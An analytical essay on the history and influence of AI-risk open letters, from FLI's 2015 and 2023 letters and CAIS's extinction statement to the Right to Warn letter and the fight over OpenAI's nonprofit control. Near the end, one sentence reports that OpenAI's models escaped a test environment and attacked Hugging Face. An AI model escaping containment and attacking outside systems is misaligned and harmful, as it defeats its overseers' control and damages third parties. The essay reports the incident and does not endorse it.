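The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had its own endowment, so it could call for a pause in 2023 without Open Philanthropy's money. It also had experience with open letters, having published its first on AI in 2015. FLI organised three of the four most prominent public statements of the decade that followed, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the other.

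| Statement | Request | Signatures | Leaders of big AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 at release, later 11,251 | DeepMind's three founders signed |
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 at launch, later more than 30,000 | Leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign |
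| CAIS's extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | Over 350 at release | The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 | The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign |

Company leaders signed when a statement cost them nothing, and stayed away when it asked them to stop building something.

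### The research letter and the Asilomar principles

The 2015 letter came out of a private conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Ó hÉigeartaigh then directed. On 11 January CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that the letter had more than 70 signatures. Four days later Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced his $10 million gift for research grants that FLI would administer, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The gift let FLI start funding a research agenda that much of the field had endorsed.

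The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) made a mild request for more research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A document of possible research topics was attached. The text mentions ending disease and poverty but not human extinction, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. The signatories include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective altruist Toby Ord, but also the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk from AI.

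It is less clear who wrote the letter. The journal *AI Magazine* printed it that December as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with ten names in the byline. The same names come first on FLI's list of signatories, in the same order, so the byline probably lists the first ten signatories rather than the people who wrote the letter. FLI gave its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, as the contact for questions.

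In January 2017 FLI held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. One was that advanced AI might profoundly alter the course of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it with matching care. Endorsing this principle didn't commit anyone to anything at the time. Six years later FLI quoted it in its pause letter and complained that nobody was doing the planning. FLI also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and said that point had come.

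### The pause letter

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it became public on 28 March. FLI asked labs to begin an immediate, public and verifiable pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. FLI also listed seven measures for policymakers, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

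The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. So one organisation and a few advisers chose the words that the public came to associate with thousands of people.

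The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March (Fortune, 2023) and more than 1,800 by 31 March. FLI had personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures in the weeks before, but anyone could sign through an online form, and somebody shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended. Vice's *The open letter to stop dangerous AI race is a huge mess* reported that impostors then signed as OpenAI head Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Commenters on *FLI open letter*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, doubted Xi's signature partly because it misspelled "People's Republic of China". Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* also reported false signatures in the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI board member, confirmed to Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures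 were fake.

FLI blamed the leak, removed the forgeries, and stopped displaying new names until it had checked them. The episode made FLI look careless, since it had told Vice that it had verified every signatory directly. The forgeries do little to discredit the letter, because the signatures that gave it weight, such as Bengio's and Russell's, were real.

Musk's signature was real too, and it raised the suspicion that a rival wanted to hold OpenAI back. He had co-founded OpenAI and later left, and he announced a competing company, xAI, that July. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which was corrected after first calling the foundation the primary donor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and called the theory "quite hilarious". Musk may still have signed for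 commercial reasons, but FLI had relied mainly on another donor's money since 2021, so it had little need to do him a favour.

Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's 12 references included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They placed FLI among longtermist organisations that dwell on imagined minds while companies exploit workers and take other people's data. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and models and hold them accountable for their products'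 outputs. They also wanted the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say, and they did not think academics should speak for them.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, pointed out that her paper was about dangers from AI that already existed.

FLI answered each objection, some better than others. It suggested defining "more powerful" by a threshold for the amount of computation in a training run. That was workable, and the European Union later adopted a threshold of this kind for the riskiest general-purpose models. Tegmark answered the objection about citations by saying that citing someone claims their support only for a single sentence. Scholars read footnotes that way, but newspaper readers may not. FLI also said it took present harms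 seriously and had backed the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. The letter itself gives these harms little space, although it mentions propaganda and lost jobs.

### What the signers had in mind

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 signatories to ask why they had signed. These were the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. The students received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, mostly in late April. Those without time for an interview could fill in a longer or a shorter questionnaire. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

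Almost none of the respondents signed with much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some, such as the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, would have welcomed a pause, but others thought it was the wrong remedy. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

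The signatories wanted to be heard, but by different audiences. Reiner thought the letter would make it easier for cautious companies to slow down, since a firm that does so alone loses ground to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others wanted the public to take notice. Baeza-Yates, who disliked the text, signed because the well-known names on the letter gave it "a potential for public impact".

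The respondents' worries were also broader than FLI's. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. They talked about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the exceptions. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4. The group shared the belief that companies were moving too fast and that the free market couldn't be left to deal with it.

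The sample is small and self-selected. About three quarters of the people contacted did not reply, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. Most of the interviews took place about a month after publication, when the letter had drawn heavy criticism and no lab had paused, so it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. However, Struckman and Kupiec contacted the early signatories, whose motives matter most because their reputations made the letter news.

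If these respondents are at all typical, critics can't assume that the signatories were all effective altruists or longtermists, and FLI can't assume that they all feared extinction. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with it completely and wrote "that's OK". Struckman and Kupiec put the number of signatories at over 50,000, far above other counts, perhaps because they included names that FLI had not checked.

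### Twenty-two words

CAIS published its statement on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence of 22 words, compared with nearly 600 words in the pause letter. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, later told Canadian MPs that he had initiated it. CAIS, by then an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised and hosted it.

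The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The text then reached the big labs, where some employees signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff had confirmed each name by email or personal contact. Altman and Gates, whose names impostors had used in March, both signed this one themselves.

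Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the sentence was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could all sign it. A menu of 30 proposals, he said, "dilutes the message". Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of accepting any one claim. If a letter makes ten independent claims, the chance that the expert accepts all of them is about 35% (0.9^10).

The MIT interviews suggest that academics are less strict than this, since Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with. The arithmetic fits company executives better, because reporters would treat an executive's signature as a promise by the company, and the executive has to consider what the company would lose by keeping it. FLI had asked OpenAI to stop its main work for six months, while CAIS asked no company to do anything.

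The signatures closely follow that difference. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the call for a pause, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*. In May the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two senior Microsoft officers and two Google executives in charge of AI policy. Meta's leaders did not sign. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) notes that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. The sentence he signed in May has no technical content, so a lack of nuance can't have been his only objection to the earlier letter.

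A statement that makes no demands can still change what people say in public, even if it changes nobody's mind. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced its *Statement on AI Risk* on LessWrong in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, which hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric. The statement's preamble gives another aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worried about the most severe risks, meaning that those experts would also know that the others shared their worry. Krueger told the MPs that for years researchers had feared for their careers if they mentioned extinction. Hinton's signature shows a researcher with that fear that the subject is now safe to raise. Hendrycks described the list as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

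The public also found the sentence easy to accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreeing required as little of the voters as it did of the executives. The wording also let governments say they were treating extinction risk as a priority while doing almost anything, or very little.

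### Left and right in 2025

FLI's statement of 22 October 2025 was nearly as short as the one from CAIS, but it made a much larger demand. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which FLI defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably".

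These conditions helped build the coalition. Critics of the 2023 letter could ask what a six-month pause would achieve, whereas a prohibition with conditions needs no date. The scientific condition gives experts a role, and the public one gives everyone else a reason to sign. The text takes no side on disputes that divide left from right, such as bias in AI systems or what content platforms should remove. It is also loose enough for people to read it differently. Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

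The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the names to show political breadth. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Each of these people can reach an audience that pays little attention to computer scientists. In its newsletter, FLI asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same letter. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The release does not name the drafters or describe how signatures were checked, though FLI had explained both after the pause letter.

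AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch. FLI announced more than 15,000 that evening, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave over 50,000, and FLI's website later showed 134,015. The last figure is about four times the pause letter's total. The increase partly reflects FLI's larger reach and the fame of the first signatories, and does not necessarily show a change in public opinion.

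FLI released a national poll with the statement. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people who want a regulated race or have no view. The 64% is the better measure of support for what the signatories asked for.

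The industry was largely absent from the list this time. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, had not signed. All three had signed the CAIS sentence. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was also missing.

### What happened after the letters of 2023

No lab paused, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported two years later that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Reiner told the MIT students that companies had probably slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise.

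Governments reacted more. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), gives the fullest account of the British side. All three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that is itself part of the debate.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; FLI publishes the pause letter; a British white paper calls it premature to regulate the underlying models |
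| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google; lab chiefs meet President Biden and, separately, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak; CAIS publishes its statement on the 30th |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety; the European Parliament adds general-purpose AI to its draft AI Act |
| Autumn 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI; governments meet at Bletchley Park and sign a declaration on its risks |

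ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation for all of this. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in coverage after its release in November 2022, and a shift towards AI's risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles in Sweden jumped from January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Coverage of extinction began even earlier. A University of Nottingham blog post reported more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. So the letters started neither the coverage nor the topic. They may well have added to both, but these counts don't isolate the days after 28 March or 30 May, when a letter's own effect would show.

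ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for why governments took up the most extreme risks. The Swedish study found that articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. If the British press behaved similarly, ministers who followed the news would have worried mainly about fake images and jobs. ChatGPT also doesn't easily explain the timing. The British white paper discussed ChatGPT and still advised waiting. Less than three months later, Sunak was planning an international summit on safety and had begun to turn a new government AI taskforce towards safety too. Something that happened between March and June must have mattered.

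There is some direct evidence that the pause letter had an effect. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, referred to it in a Commons debate while arguing that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed it, became head of the taskforce. He had also published a warning about the race towards human-level AI, so his signature was hardly the reason for the appointment, but it evidently didn't rule him out. Three days after the letter was published, FLI claimed in its FAQs that UNESCO was already using it to press governments on UNESCO's existing principles for AI ethics. FLI also mentioned a complaint that another group made to the US Federal Trade Commission that week, though the group had probably been preparing it for longer.

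The case that the CAIS statement led to the British summit is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Ritchie and colleagues write that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak in May, discussed how severe the existential risk was, and argued that Britain could lead a summit. CAIS did not publish the statement until 30 May. By then the executives had also met Biden, and Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the dangers warranted government intervention. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit as early as 2018.

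CAIS probably added publicity. A prime minister who has heard about extinction from three executives in a private meeting may worry about looking foolish if he repeats it, but he can do so at little risk once several hundred scientists have signed their names to the same concern. If so, the statement helped Sunak's plan, and perhaps sped it up, but wasn't its origin. Effective altruists who advised governments from the inside could have had a large influence even if neither letter had existed.

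The American order is harder still to trace to a letter. It covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers as well as the most powerful models. The part closest to the pause letter required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. FLI had asked for oversight and tracking of such systems. But Altman, whose company FLI wanted to stop, had been asking for government licences for them, so the White House was hearing similar advice from him too.

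The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union, and singled out the risks of frontier AI. Britain turned its taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute, with £100 million to spend. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he declined to rush into regulation, asking how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

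## Have letters addressed to a single company changed what it did?

The effects of letters about a particular company's contracts or legal structure are easier to judge than those of the pause letter or the extinction statement, which did not single out one company and so did not require any company to respond individually. Anyone can compare what the company planned before the letter with what it did afterwards. OpenAI was the main target of two such campaigns. In 2024, current and former staff of AI companies demanded the freedom to warn about risks, and in 2025 several groups tried to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control over it. OpenAI made concessions in both cases. But it had begun making them before the 2024 letter appeared, and in 2025 it also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk and investigations by two states.

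### A right to warn

Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the dangers of their systems than they are required to disclose. Employees could reveal these dangers, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories didn't involve any. They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away money they had already earned. It would set up an anonymous channel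 through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had started to meet the first demand before the signatories published the letter. In mid-May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity. Sam Altman apologised within days, and by the end of the month OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise. Most of the credit belongs to reporters and to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to make the promise and said so publicly. The blogger thezvi, often a severe critic of OpenAI, writes in *OpenAI #15* that the company moved swiftly to put things right after that. Joshua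 Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later called Kokotajlo's stand "genuinely heroic". VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had also announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, after two leaders of its safety research left.

The June letter came too late to have caused the change in OpenAI's contracts, but its signatories can claim some influence over that change because Kokotajlo was one of them.

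The letter may have had more effect on other companies, though there is little evidence either way. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also gave staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, though to a company officer rather than a regulator. These changes satisfy much of the first principle and a weak version of the second. Anthropic had seen OpenAI's embarrassment in May, which could explain the changes without the letter. No leading lab appears to have accepted the fourth principle, which would require it to tolerate some leaks. California has since passed a law protecting some whistleblowers at AI companies.

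Several named signatories had ties to effective altruism or to groups that its donors fund. Kokotajlo had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in the movement, and Daniel Ziegler at Redwood Research. Jacob Hilton had moved from OpenAI to the research nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. These ties may explain how the signatories knew one another, but the principles would help an employee worried about bias as much as one worried about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter, said in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* that she had grown tired of open letters and had declined to sign some she agreed with. She liked this one because it dealt with accountability inside the companies and avoided the vague wording that large coalitions tend to produce.

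Fast Company also describes a much more effective employee letter, which hundreds of OpenAI employees sent to the board after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman got his job back. Those employees could threaten to leave together, and OpenAI could hardly have run without them. Eight of the 13 people behind the 2024 letter had already left their companies, so they could not make the same threat.

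### The argument about OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise more money, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public goal. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

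On 17 April 2025, more than 30 people and organisations wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the plan. They published the letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), six days later. Its main authors were Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, who runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Hedley is a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety. By May, Hedley was a senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*).

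The authors' case runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's articles of incorporation say that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Building AGI is one way to serve the purpose, but it is not the purpose itself.
2. The directors of a charity must serve its stated purpose and can't simply swap it for another good cause. A Delaware court held in 1991 that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.
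3. Control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money, because money could no longer buy that much influence over AGI.
4. The board therefore may not give up control, even at a fair price. The authors imagine a charity for safe nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.
5. Attorneys general enforce charity law on the public's behalf. They would lose most of their power over OpenAI's business once the nonprofit lost control, so they had to act before the restructuring.

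The claim that no amount of money could replace nonprofit control is the easiest to dispute. OpenAI had told a court that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff, and a nonprofit gains little from controlling a company that has fallen behind. The letter responded that a lead over competitors helps humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than those competitors would, and that nonprofit control was the main reason to think so. The economist Luigi Zingales, a signatory, doubted that capping returns at 100 times the investment put investors off. But Obsolete reported that OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October, most of which investors could reportedly reclaim if the restructuring missed its deadlines.

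No court has decided who was right. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching OpenAI's charitable trust and asked for $150 billion in damages and a return to the old structure. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. According to Michigan Public (2026), this meant the jury did not have to decide whether there had been a breach. The court also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Fortune (2026).

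### OpenAI's reversal

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company was also under other pressures, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter changed its decision.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI |
| About April 2024 | Bonta's office begins its investigation |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces that the new corporation will control the business |
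| January 2025 | A coalition of California nonprofits urges Bonta to investigate |
| February 2025 | Musk and other investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets |
| 4 March 2025 | A federal judge refuses to block the restructuring but offers an early trial |
| 9 April 2025 | The California coalition petitions Bonta to halt the plan |
| 17 April 2025 | Hedley and the other signatories write to both attorneys general |
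| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| 4 August 2025 | A joint letter asks OpenAI seven questions about the revised plan |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes the restructuring on terms set by the attorneys general |

The letter started neither state's investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations, and Jennings had said publicly that Delaware was investigating too. OpenAI attributed the reversal to discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. That is the most plausible explanation, because the attorneys general had the power to stop the plan, though OpenAI may also have said this to please them while it still needed their approval. The letter may have strengthened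 their position, because it gave them an objection that a higher payment to the nonprofit could not resolve, and its signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

Musk's lawsuit was also a real threat. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge thought Musk had not shown a likelihood of success but was prepared to hold a trial that autumn. But Musk was an awkward ally for the attorneys general. Bonta's office refused to let him sue in California's name, citing the financial interest he had through a competitor, xAI. Reuters reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Fidelity) that the office stayed involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits. Hinton, who signed the April letter, welcomed an effort that "does not involve Elon Musk".

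OpenAI also conceded less than the headlines suggested. In their follow-up of 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025), Hedley, Whitmer and three co-authors welcomed the reversal as a sign that the board was listening, but pointed out that OpenAI had not said what "control" meant. A controlling shareholder can usually elect directors, but it does not manage the company. The directors would still have to balance the mission against profit, and only large shareholders could take them to court for neglecting the mission. Hedley, Whitmer and their co-authors knew of no reported case of shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation doing so. OpenAI also now said openly that it would abolish the caps on investors' profits.

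The letter called on OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the new corporation's certificate of incorporation, and either to give the nonprofit enough power to enforce that priority, including the power to dismiss directors, or to set up some other independent enforcement. Three days later, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan and stressed the "intense competition from for-profit companies". Obsolete, which obtained OpenAI's letter, concluded that the company feared anything that would slow its fundraising.

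The August letter was addressed to OpenAI itself. The group that wrote the April letter organised it with the Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 signatories, including nine former OpenAI staff and the actor Stephen Fry, and the total later passed 10,000. The signatories asked whether OpenAI still had a legal duty to put its mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially. They also asked to see the agreement that sets out the nonprofit's powers over the business. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, says OpenAI responded with legal demands. A separate effect of this letter is hard to find, because the answers that did come arrived in October through the attorneys general.

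### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier arrangements:

| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
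| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can dismiss them, and can halt model releases |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the 20 concessions |
| Most directors independent | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
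| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | Yes | No by default | Yes, among the company's principles |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The outcome clearly improves on OpenAI's December plan but is clearly worse than the old structure. The December plan is the better baseline for judging the letters' influence, since OpenAI would presumably have carried it out if nobody had objected. But the attorneys general might have demanded many of the same concessions without any letters.

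The organisers failed to stop the restructuring, which was their main request. It removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The mission takes priority over money in safety and security decisions, but not in other decisions where the two might conflict, such as those about lobbying. Shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. The promise to stop competing with a safer project is not in the founding certificate, so it does not legally bind the corporation.

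The nonprofit's reported stake in OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $130 billion, but much of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. Its share of the company rose to 26%, from somewhere between 9% and 19%. The organisers worry that the nonprofit's right to extra shares gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution, because the right applies only if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

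The nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors, so the nonprofit's directors were in effect supervising themselves. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), Whitmer called on OpenAI to hire staff for the Safety and Security Committee and appoint more independent directors with expertise in AI safety. Ten months after the restructuring, Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to oversight. OpenAI was required to name a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and had not yet done so. It had added two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

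Some evidence suggests that the powers matter in practice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the details are not public, and the committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may be unrelated to the new terms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The organisers could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs.

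### A coalition with other roots

The 9 April petition came from the leaders of more than 50 California nonprofits. Their coalition, later named EyesOnOpenAI, grew to more than 60 charities, foundations and labour groups. It is associated with the San Francisco Foundation, a local grant-maker, and co-chaired by Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity. These groups did not originate in effective altruism. Judith Bell of the foundation said in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that they were concerned because OpenAI was effectively one of the largest nonprofits in history and had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. California charities also had a precedent from the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and the state made it fund large new health foundations.

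In SFF's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), the coalition asked Bonta to take legal action to halt the restructuring until the alleged abuse of charitable assets had been addressed. It also asked for a full accounting of the assets' value and for their transfer to one or more independent nonprofits. The April letter from Hedley and others said the nonprofit should keep control of the business, whatever anyone offered for it. The coalition was more concerned that the public should receive full value and that OpenAI's executives should have no say over the money.

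Both campaigns got part of what they wanted. The nonprofit kept some control and received a larger stake, but the coalition failed to get a separate, independent nonprofit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

The coalition's existence makes it very hard to argue that a group linked to effective altruism caused the result. If Hedley had never written a letter, Bonta would still have had the petition, Musk's lawsuit and a year-old investigation. The difference between the two sets of demands suggests where the letter mattered most. Local charities had little reason to bargain over model releases or OpenAI's promise to stop competing, whereas the letter asked for that promise and for an enforceable duty to put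 safe AGI first. The safety terms are therefore the most likely to have been weaker without the letter. This inference is shaky, because officials negotiating with an AI company could have thought of safety themselves. A lawyer in Jennings's office called OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise, "one of the key concessions that we got", but that doesn't show who first persuaded the office of its importance.

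### The subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Musk was backing its critics. In the summer and autumn of 2025, it used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists Encode, the Midas Project, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Whitmer's organisation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, learned of the subpoenas on 19 August, fifteen days after the joint letter was released.

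OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly defended the company in October. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and that a safety group siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions". OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding the campaign. The Decoder quoted Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as telling the San Francisco Standard that the critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funding.

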